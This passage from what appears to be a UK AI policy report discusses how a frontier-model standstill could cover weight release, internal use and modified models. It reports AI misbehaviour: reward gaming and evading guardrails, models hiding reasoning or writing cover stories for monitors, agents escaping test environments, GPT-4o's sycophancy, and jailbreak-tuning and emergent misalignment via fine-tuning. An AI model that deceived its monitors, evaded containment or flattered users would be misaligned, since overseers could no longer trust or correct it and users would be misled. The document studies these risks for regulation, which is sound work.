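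The wording might be, again only as an illustration: "A developer also makes a model available if it gives any person the model's weights, or files that would let a person run the model, or one of similar ability, using material already public. This does not apply to a company that holds the weights securely and solely on the developer's behalf. Consent to other forms of access does not cover giving anyone the weights. A developer must not publish the weights of a frontier model until 90 days after it notifies the Secretary of State, who may shorten that period if AISI advises that publication would add little risk, or extend it once to complete a named test. The developer must report a theft or leak immediately, and a theft or leak does not end a hold."

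## Use inside the developer's own company

A developer that keeps its weights secret and sells no access to a model can still use the model extensively itself. It is unclear whether the core order covers that use. The order forbids making the model available to "any other person", and a company's engineers are legally separate persons from the company. Read literally, the order would stop the company from giving them any access. A court would more likely treat employees as the company itself, because a company can act only through people, but it might not treat contractors the same way. Parliament should settle the point expressly, because it determines whether a standstill controls only who gets a model or also what its owner does with it.

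### Five kinds of internal use

A developer cannot make a model without training it, and training involves some activity by the model. In reinforcement learning, one of the main methods, the model attempts tasks by trial and error, and software rewards it for passing tests. The tasks may involve writing programs and using tools. Developers also give models similar work outside training to find out what they can do.

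Staff assistance is ordinary office use, such as when an engineer asks for some code, reads it and decides whether to keep it. Autonomous research gives the model much more freedom. The engineer sets a goal, and agents plan experiments, run them and choose the next ones. The same engineer may do both in one morning, so a rule that separates them needs a more definite criterion than the type of job.

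A developer can also use a model internally to benefit outsiders. It might screen customers' accounts for fraud, which, like the spam filter discussed earlier, raises few frontier dangers. Or it might sell the model's output. If a bank emails a question to one of the developer's employees, who types it into the model, the bank has arguably used the model through a service, so the core order would apply. If the developer chooses the questions itself and sells the bank a finished report, the order probably does not apply.

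Some people in the industry already favour keeping the most capable models inside the leading companies and letting outsiders benefit through products sold for business, science and mathematics. Mills (2026) describes this proposal in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

### The case for covering internal use

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic by 24 February 2026, at least six weeks before its announcement on 7 April. Even a hold triggered by the first outside partner's access would have missed some of that period of internal use.

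A developer may use a model internally to build the next one. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the Prime Minister read MPs part of a letter from AISI. AISI wrote that developers have begun to use AI to create their next models, and that there are signs this is speeding up their progress. It considers it highly uncertain how far this will go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement.

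Internal use matters for a standstill because a fault in an unreleased model can affect its successors. Mills reports that more capable models are better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by getting round safety guardrails. If such a model helps write the training tasks or safety tests for the next one, its faults may reach the public through that later model, even though officials held back the original.

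Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. People at both companies were discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, and some thought training should stop.

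Her sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But in the replies she quotes, the companies do not dispute that the stronger models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It also said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic's reply supports covering internal use, although the company was not asking for a law.

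A standstill that restricts only release could increase internal use. Developers reserve a large number of chips to serve customers at launch. If officials postpone the launch, the developer will want to use those chips in the meantime, and more autonomous research is an obvious choice. The standstill would then help the developer build a stronger model while protecting the public from the postponed one.

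A model can also cause damage without having customers, as OpenAI's test incident in July 2026 showed. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. The operators had left the agents to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction. AISI has since warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

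*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) states the government's principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. A standstill that exempted every model without customers would do little to uphold that principle.

### The case for leaving internal use alone

A total ban on internal use would prevent testing and stop the developer from repairing a fault that AISI found. Some safety work requires making a model more dangerous. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could before deciding whether to publish it. A developer may also want to use a strong new model to find weaknesses in its own security before thieves do.

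These are good reasons to exempt training and testing, but a developer could stretch the exemption. Having agents improve the company's training software is, in a sense, a test of how well they can do research. The rule already suggested for outside testers would help by ending the exemption once the developer used the model's output for another purpose. A company could measure whether its agents can write better training software, but it could not then use that software to train its next model.

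Internal use is harder to monitor than external release. Anyone can see a public launch, and a customer can tell officials when a private trial began, but internal use leaves records only on the company's machines, and the company decides what to record. Officials would depend on inspections and on employees willing to report a breach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak protection for whistleblowers as a separate gap in UK law, but Parliament would need to close that gap before any limit on internal use could work well.

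Most of this activity also takes place outside the UK, mainly in American companies' offices and data centres. A ban on what engineers do there would be far harder to enforce than a ban on selling to British customers. Developers that stopped this activity to comply would fall behind any rival that ignored the ban.

Finally, a company-wide ban would block uses that pose little danger. An engineer can safely use a new model to tidy a spreadsheet, provided that the model can access little else. The ban would take a useful tool away from everyone in the company in order to stop a few research teams from doing something risky.

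These objections are convincing against a rule that freezes all internal use, but much weaker against a duty to tell officials about the model and keep it secure, which would not disrupt most of the work.

### What existing rules require

California's SB 53 is the most detailed law on internal use, though it mostly requires documentation and reporting. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must have a safety framework that covers the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of those risks (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025).

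SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyber-attack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
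- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition suits internal use because it covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment. An agent that escapes from a laboratory could meet the definition even if it had no customers. However, the threshold is so high that a developer could honestly conclude that a worrying model fell below it.

California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these incidents include a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. The reports would give officials useful information, but only after something had gone wrong.

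These duties don't make a developer wait before using a model internally. The public transparency report is due only when the developer deploys the model to outsiders, so a developer might never publish one for a model it kept for its own staff. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied earlier, requiring safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability before the initial training of a covered model began. The legislature left those requirements out of SB 53.

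The European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, considers that a developer places a model on the market if it uses the model internally for processes essential to providing a product or service to others, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that screened job applicants in Paris with an unreleased model would therefore have placed it on the market.

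This reading would cover a developer that sold a held model's work to European clients. It applies less clearly to autonomous research, because agents that spend a month designing a new model may not be providing anything to a customer or affecting anyone's rights. The Commission could argue that the research is essential to the company's future products, but that argument would cover nearly everything a technology company does. The Commission's test therefore clearly covers an ordinary recruitment tool, but it is unclear whether it covers autonomous research, the use that most worries AISI.

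A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of when a model reaches 10^25 computing operations in training, or it becomes known that the model will. This is a sensible precedent because the duty can arise before anyone uses the finished model. But the Commission describes a provider as a company that places a model on the market, so a developer that intended to keep a model entirely for its own research might argue that it was not a provider and had no duty to notify.

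The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. However, its guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. A UK drafter who wants the Commission's interpretation should write it into the statute, rather than borrow the phrase "placing on the market" and rely on British judges to interpret it the same way.

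In Britain, the business committee groups internal deployment with training and containment, and calls for containment to be "enforceable". Containment means keeping a model within the systems its developer has chosen for it. In its summary, the committee mentions agents that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, which helps explain why a developer's promise would not satisfy it. The committee covers the power to stop a model under a separate heading, which suggests it thinks safeguards inside the company should apply even when officials have not ordered a hold.

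A different group of MPs, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had raised the issue in September. Its letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked whether voluntary commitments by frontier companies were still sufficient, whether ministers were considering statutory requirements, and what reporting rules applied to incidents like OpenAI's. These questions are not proposals, but a duty to notify officials of internal use would answer part of them.

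### The companies' own thresholds

Developers already accept that a model can become too capable for unrestricted internal use. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that nine companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises extra precautions. Some of these thresholds concern AI research, where the danger can arise before launch.

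OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two such levels. A model reached "High" if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reached "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research, or if it delivered a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, which is stricter than a hold on release.

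Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reached its thresholds for machine learning research. Before that, the reviews had applied to external launches. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Past that point, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

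These thresholds identify the right danger and do not depend on a launch date. But the company decides whether its model has crossed them, which is rarely obvious. A model might plan and run good experiments yet fail at some routine tasks that a junior researcher manages every day. Companies can also rewrite their policies, as OpenAI did recently when it adopted new requirements. Parliament could borrow the idea of a research threshold, but AISI should decide how to measure it.

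### From notification to a full hold

Officials could intervene at four levels. In the table, each level includes the duties to its left, and "secure" means under conditions that AISI has set.

| Internal use | Notification | Security conditions | Limits on named uses | Full hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Allowed | Allowed if secure | Allowed if secure | Allowed if secure |
| Testing the model | Allowed | Allowed if secure | Allowed if secure | Allowed if secure |
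| Staff assistance | Allowed after notice | Allowed if secure | Allowed if secure | Forbidden |
| Autonomous AI research | Allowed after notice | Allowed if secure | Needs consent | Forbidden |
| Work made for a customer | Allowed after notice | Allowed if secure | Needs consent | Forbidden |

A duty to notify AISI would place little burden on the developer. Before using a frontier model for anything beyond training and testing it, the developer would tell AISI what the model can do, how many staff will use it and what its agents can connect to. This duty has to be in the Act itself, because officials cannot make an order about a model they do not know exists. AISI would have to keep the information confidential, since news of a powerful unreleased model could move a company's share price.

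Developers would be more willing to report early if they gained something from it. Time after notification could count towards a later hold on release, provided AISI could test a version close to the final one. If Anthropic had notified AISI of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days of a 90-day hold would have passed by the day of the announcement.

Security conditions would limit the damage if a model behaved badly or somebody tried to steal it. The developer might have to keep agents off the open internet, give them access only to the files they need and make sure a person can stop them quickly. Logs should record an agent's actions, such as the connections it makes, as well as its written reasoning. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

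The same conditions should apply during training and testing, when a model may already be using tools. AISI should follow them too, since it has reported its own incident.

Limits on named uses would deal with the two activities that most undermine a hold on release. For autonomous research, the limit could apply to an event that engineers can recognise, such as an agent starting or directing the training of another frontier model. Large training runs are expensive and fairly rare, so officials could consider each request. A legal limit based on the share of work that a model leads would be unworkable, because the share depends on how someone rates thousands of tasks. Under limits on named uses, an engineer could still ask the held model to explain an error message.

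For work sold to outsiders, the limit should apply to what the model produces for a particular customer. A broader ban on supplying anything the model had helped to make would block routine software updates, because developers use their models to write code. It would also cover published research, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for which an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, even though publishing a proof does not let readers put their own requests to the model. The limit should cover a custom plan for breaking into a company's network, even if the buyer never has access to the model that wrote it.

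annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes something close to a full hold in a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. No checkpoint could be used for anything except safety testing until a fixed number of days after the developer had filed its hash with an auditor. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems, such as those that appear when many agents work together, take longer to find.

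A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing one number in the weights changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The auditor could therefore check later that the model in use was the one that had completed the waiting period, without keeping a copy that spies might steal. Officials would still need inspections and whistleblowers to find any model that the developer never filed.

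The proposal would let developers continue training during the wait. Blocking training as well, annawang argues, would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Improvements in method would also pile up during the delay and could then produce a sudden jump in ability. The wait would apply only to models that are above a minimum level of ability and substantially more capable than the last model to complete it. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early to respond to a specific incident.

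A 10-day delay would be less disruptive than it sounds, because staff would always have a slightly out-of-date model to work with. If a developer filed new checkpoints on 1, 8 and 15 March, its staff could use them from 11, 18 and 25 March. With a 90-day delay, they could not use the first checkpoint until 30 May, which would be a serious handicap in such a fast-moving field.

A full hold would be too hard to enforce as a standing rule for every frontier model, because officials cannot easily see whether a foreign company is obeying it. Notification and security conditions should apply to all frontier models in internal use, and the limits on research and customer work should apply automatically while a release is on hold. Officials should keep the full hold for cases where AISI has specific evidence that a developer cannot control a model or protect its weights. The full hold should be short,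 because the remedy is usually better containment, which the developer can start on at once.

The following wording illustrates how an order could treat internal use: "Staff and contractors who use the model only for the developer's own work are not other persons under this order. A developer must notify AISI before using a frontier model for any purpose except training or testing that model, and must meet the security and record-keeping conditions that AISI sets for all internal use. Without the consent of the Secretary of State, the developer must not (a) allow the model to start or direct the training of another frontier model, or (b) supply a customer with work the model has produced for that customer. If AISI reports specific evidence that the developer cannot control or secure the model, the Secretary of State may forbid all internal use for up to 30 days, except training, testing and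 repairs carried out under AISI's conditions."

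## When a changed model counts as a new one

After launch, developers train their models further, rewrite system prompts, adjust filters, connect new tools and let the models compute for longer, often without changing the model's name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness during its first year in ChatGPT. Parliament therefore has to decide which changes are material, meaning large enough to require a fresh review and perhaps a new hold. Some changes have to count, or a developer could get a weak version cleared and then improve it as much as it liked, but counting every change could mean a 90-day wait for minor fixes such as correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt.

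The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposes that material changes to a model's capabilities or safeguards should trigger reassessment. This is a good starting point, but it leaves open how large a change must be and who measures it. The simplest answer would be a numerical threshold, such as the EU's.

### The EU's one-third rule

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the EU AI Act does not specify who is responsible for a general-purpose model that somebody else has modified, or what kind of modification creates a new model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats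 a modification as an indication of such a change if it used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Both the modifier and the original provider may then have duties, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A company that only builds a model into its own product is unlikely to have duties under these rules.

A modifier often doesn't know how much computing the original developer used. If it can't find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25 operations for the most powerful class of models. This can be much lower than a third of the actual figure, which would be 10^26 operations, or thirty times the substitute limit, for a model trained with 3×10^26. A developer that keeps its figures secret can therefore cause customers who modify its model to become providers after using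 less computing.

The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any later development by the original provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after launch. The exception is a new large pre-training run (the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text), which does create a new model, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025).

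The Commission's draft was stricter. It would have treated a company's changes to its own model as a new model above the same one-third threshold, according to MHC's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. Dropping this rule was tolerable in the EU because a provider's duties continue for as long as it develops the model. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists documentation, copyright and other obligations that extend to changes made after launch. Under a UK standstill, a model that still counted as the same one after a change would already have completed its hold, so the developer could make the change without permission.

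Clifford Chance also points out that models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have extra time to comply, and that a provider could argue it keeps this extra time even after modifying them. A UK Act would need to deal with the same argument. Otherwise, if a model was already on sale when the Act took effect, its provider could keep making it more capable for years without a first review.

### Working the compute test

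Suppose Parliament applied the one-third rule to the original developer. The developer has trained a model with 3×10^26 operations, so the threshold is 10^26. It then improves the model through reinforcement learning, in runs that each use 1.5×10^25 operations, or 5% of the original training compute.

| Runs since the last review | Operations in those runs | Share of original training | Fresh review if each run counts alone | Fresh review if the runs are added up |
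|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5×10^25 | 5% | No | No |
| 6 | 9×10^25 | 30% | No | No |
| 7 | 1.05×10^26 | 35% | No | Yes |

If the law counts each training run separately, the developer can keep training the model indefinitely without triggering a new review. To prevent this, the law would have to count the total training since the last version that officials reviewed. The seventh run would then trigger a new review.

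After that review the count returns to zero, but Parliament also has to choose the new base. If the base rises to include the seven runs, it becomes 4.05×10^26 operations, and a third of it is 1.35×10^26. Nine more runs would reach that figure exactly, and the tenth would exceed it. The interval between reviews would keep growing as the model got stronger, so it would be better to keep the original base of 3×10^26.

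The count should also follow each version's own history. If the developer puts four runs into a coding version and four others into a chemistry version, each version is at 20%. If it later combines the two versions, the resulting model is at 40% and needs a review.

Even with these fixes, the threshold is very high. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. This developer could use almost that much computing on improvements alone without needing a review.

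### What a little training can add

A threshold of one third would be sensible if the danger rose roughly in proportion to the computing used, but later training can increase the danger by far more than its share of the computing.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually full figures. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo and colleagues started from the base version of the company's V3 model. They gave it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming and rewarded it for right answers, without showing it how to reason. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% when they took the most common of several answers to each question.

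This training took about 101,000 chip-hours, or 3.6% of the roughly 2.8 million used for V3. Its share of operations was probably even smaller, because chips do less arithmetic per hour when a model is writing out attempts than when it is learning from text. Under the one-third rule, DeepSeek could have repeated this training many times before the result counted as a new model.

Muennighoff and colleagues used much less in *s1* (2025). They fine-tuned an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Fine-tuning raised the number of AIME problems the model solved from 8 to 15 out of 30. The researchers then made it reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, and it solved 17. The worked reasoning came from a stronger Google model, so part of the gain depended on training Google had already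 done.

These results probably overstate how much the next 5% would improve a frontier model in 2026. Both studies began with models that had little or no training of this kind, while today's frontier models have had a lot. But large gains still occur late in development, as AISI found when a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview did better than the earlier one on simulated attacks. Luck could explain some of that difference, because each version had only ten attempts at the network attack.

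A model can also improve without any training. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), Folkerts and colleagues at AISI tested seven models on two simulated attacks, one of them the 32-step attack on a company network. Letting a model process and write 100 million tokens of text per attempt, instead of 10 million, improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. The operator needed no particular skill to get them. Newer models made a bigger difference. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released about 18 months later.

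A developer that raises its limit on how long a model may work can make the model noticeably better at hacking without changing its weights. Officials can prepare for this by setting a high limit when they first test the model and recording it. The developer could then raise its own limit up to that level without a new review.

OpenAI also no longer seems to consider later training minor. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues "any frontier reinforcement learning training run", and it sets no minimum size for those runs. The proposal concerns the developer's own safety case, and a new official review before every run would be excessive. Still, a rule that ignores six runs in a row is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's proposal.

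Compute is still useful as a backstop. Developers can report how much they have used, and officials can apply the rule without first agreeing on what the model can do. A developer that has added a third to a model's training compute should expect a review even if its own tests found no new capabilities.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some changes alter how a model behaves but leave its abilities largely unchanged. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

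OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the flattery to an update that combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. People sometimes like an answer because it agrees with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them.

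OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. On 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

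OpenAI did not say how much computing the update used, but it was almost certainly far less than a third. The committee's wording might not cover it either. The model had not become more capable, and flattery has little to do with refusals, filters or account checks, though a lawyer could argue that the reward signal was a safeguard. A definition meant to cover changes like this one needs to mention behaviour as well.

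That does not mean officials should have held the update. It would have passed a test for help with nerve agents, and OpenAI reversed it within days, long before a 90-day hold would have ended. If officials had to review every change of personality, they would also be regulating chatbots' manners. The changes that matter for a standstill are narrower, such as a greater tendency to deceive the people monitoring the model, escape their control or give way when somebody repeats a dangerous request. The same kind of training mistake could cause any of these, and the developer might again not know about it at launch.

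### "Substantially modified" and the EU Code of Practice

SB 53 requires a transparency report for "substantially modified" frontier models as well as new ones, but it does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must instead explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a report.

This is consistent with the rest of the Act. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act's approach as trusting companies to design suitable risk management practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The law is partly meant to generate evidence for later policy, and seeing where different companies draw the line may help with that. Under a standstill, though, each company would be deciding whether the state could delay its own product. A developer that candidly called its changed model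 new could have to wait, while less candid developers released models with the same change.

California adds up the computing used to train a model for one purpose, to determine whether it exceeds 10^26 operations and is therefore a frontier model. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Under this rule, further training does not change the status of a model already over the limit.

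The EU has a more detailed list in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which companies may sign to help demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that explanation. The Code's examples are:

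- a condition that the developer itself had listed as undermining its explanation has come about;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing per answer;
- people are using the model, or building it into systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
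- new evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

"Propensities" are what a model tends to do, and "affordances" are what its surroundings let it do. "Propensities" covers a change like the GPT-4o update much better than "capabilities or safeguards" does, and "affordances" covers a model that has just gained access to a company's payment system. The first example on the list is also worth copying. If a developer tells AISI that a model is safe because it cannot complete a certain attack without human help, and a later version can, there should be little dispute that the later version counts as a new model.

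The last two examples are different because the model itself may not have changed. An accident at one company might reveal a danger in every similar model. Officials should be able to act on that through an order against continued supply, which the core wording already allows. If such discoveries counted as material changes, an accident at one company could immediately put a rival developer in breach of the law without any action on its part.

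The Code requires a developer that deliberately changes a model to complete the new assessment and updated report before making the change available. But the developer can send the update to the AI Office up to five business days after confirming it. If the AI Office agrees that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can supply an interim report and take up to 15 more business days. The developer therefore has to check its own work before release, but doesn't need outside approval. Parliament could borrow the Code's list of triggers, but it would need to set its own waiting period.

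### Trying the tests on real changes

The table applies the possible tests to seven changes. "Doubt" means the answer depends on facts the developer has not published or on how strictly officials read the test.

| Change | Over one third of compute | More capable | Weaker safeguards | New tools or autonomy | New users or uses | Six months since review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on V3 | No | Yes | Doubt | No | No | No |
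| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint | Doubt | Yes | Doubt | No | No | No |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | No | Doubt | No | No | No |
| Offering Fable 5.2 as Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Web search for Claude, March 2025 | No | Doubt | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 4 Carbon opened to the public | No | No | Doubt | No | Yes | No |
| gpt-oss a year after publication | No | Doubt | No | No | Doubt | Yes |

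The capability test settles most cases where the weights have changed, but it is expensive and noisy. A score may rise by two points because the model improved or by chance. Officials should look only at the abilities that worried them in the first review, and ask whether the gain would make a practical difference to an attacker. A model probably needs a new hold if it used to fail halfway through an attack and now finishes it, but a model that already explains chemistry well does not need one just because it has become better at school mathematics.

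Safeguards need their own test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, have different safeguards but share the same underlying model, so a test of compute or weights alone would not distinguish them. Removing or relaxing a safeguard should require a fresh review if officials relied on it when they cleared the model, but strengthening one should not.

Replacing a safeguard is harder to classify. Suppose a developer swaps an expensive filter for a cheaper one and says the two are equally good. If the old filter let through two of 1,000 test requests about weapons and the new one lets through 20, the developer has weakened the safeguard, whatever its engineers intended. The developer should run the same requests through both filters before switching. It should also test ordinary requests, because a filter that blocks everything would pass the first test but be useless to customers.

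New tools vary even more in their effect. When Anthropic gave Claude web search in March 2025, the model could find recent information, but most users wanted it for news and shopping. Letting an agent run code on outside computers for several days without asking permission is a much larger step. As with the token budget, officials should record which tools and how much freedom the model had when they tested it. For example, OpenAI gave gpt-oss a web browser during its biology tests, so adding a browser later would not take the model beyond what those tests covered.

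This test should apply only to tools the developer supplies. When a travel company connects a cleared model to its booking system, it gives the model a new tool, but officials cannot review every such connection, and a hold would do little about a risk that arises in one company's software. If the developer launches a general service that lets any customer's agent control a computer, officials can review that service once.

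A model does not become new just because more people use it. When Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to everyone on 10 November, the danger grew because more people could misuse it. During a hold, the rule that a developer needs consent for each expansion deals with that danger. Once officials have cleared a model for the public, they have already accepted the risk from additional users. A new use is usually a matter for the regulator of that sector, who knows more than AISI about mortgages or X-rays. However, if officials cleared a model only for limited use, such as defensive work by named security teams, its developer should have to return to them before offering it for anything else.

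Elapsed time is the weakest test by itself. The Code of Practice requires an updated Model Report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, but it exempts a developer if the model has not changed since the last report, if the developer will launch a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer compared with a suitable reference model. The six-month rule is therefore mainly useful for catching small changes that have accumulated. In the worked example, a developer that completed one run a month would reach only 30% after six months, so a six-monthly check would come before the compute test required anything.

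A British version could have AISI retest the most capable models every six months while they remained on sale. Officials would impose a new hold only if a test found a problem, since suspending a service merely because six months had passed would hurt customers for no reason. Retesting gpt-oss might help hospitals and banks learn what to defend against, but its released weights could not be recalled.

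All these tests need to measure changes from the last version that officials reviewed. If a developer compares each update only with the one before, it can relax a filter by 1% every week without any single update counting as a material change. Officials still need a quick way to sort important updates from trivial ones, since a developer may make several in a week.

### When somebody else changes the model

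Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model on its own servers and keeps the resulting weights there. A hospital might use this to teach a model the hospital's format for discharge letters.

A company's fine-tuning service can also make a model dangerous. In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), Murphy, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to accept requests they would normally refuse. The altered models would help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and other crimes. The researchers had access only to the companies' fine-tuning services, so keeping the weights secret did not prevent this.

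A customer can also make a model less safe without meaning to. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, none of which mentioned ethics or politics. When they asked the altered model open questions on other subjects, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user in the examples asked for it for a security class.

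When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's service, the restriction should bind the developer, which does the training, can inspect the examples, runs the finished version and can switch it off. Most customers could not test whether a model helps with weapons, and would have no reason to think of doing so. But reviewing every customer's fine-tune would halt the service, so officials should review the service instead, by having testers try to produce the most dangerous version it allows. Once officials have cleared the service, a hospital could fine-tune a model to write letters in a new format without further permission. A developer should need a new review if it adds fine-tuning to a model that did not offer it before, or relaxes its checks on customers' examples.

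Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot control how others fine-tune the model or inspect the examples they use, and often it will never learn that a new version exists. Making the developer answer for each version would be unfair, and also pointless, because it could not obey an order to withdraw them. Its responsibility is to show, before publication, what a malicious fine-tune could do.

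Most of those who fine-tune open weights are hobbyists, students and small companies. A duty to notify the government when they change a model would burden all of them, and anyone with bad intentions would ignore it. The criminal law can deal with a person who builds a model to help with poisoning. A standstill is better suited to organisations large enough to be developers in their own right.

The EU's one-third rule works much better for modifiers than for original developers. A modifier knows how much computing it has used, and a company that has used this much has the money to deal with AISI. Some companies do pass the threshold. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, released Composer 2, a model built on the open weights of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing in the final model came from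 the base, so Cursor's own share was about three times the base's, or nine times the EU's threshold. Whether or not Composer 2 was a frontier model, it makes little sense to treat Moonshot, Kimi's developer, as responsible for it.

Anyone who modifies a model without knowing the original figure should be able to ask AISI whether the result counts as a new model. AISI could answer yes or no without revealing a trade secret. The law should also follow the EU in treating work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own. Otherwise a developer could hire a contractor to carry out the seventh run and claim that an unrelated party had done it.

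The rule would still miss a cheap fine-tune that made an open model much more dangerous, which *s1* suggests is possible. Officials should therefore be able to serve an order on a named modifier if they have evidence that its version is significantly more dangerous than the one they reviewed. This would help only if they learned of the version before the modifier published it, which will rarely happen.

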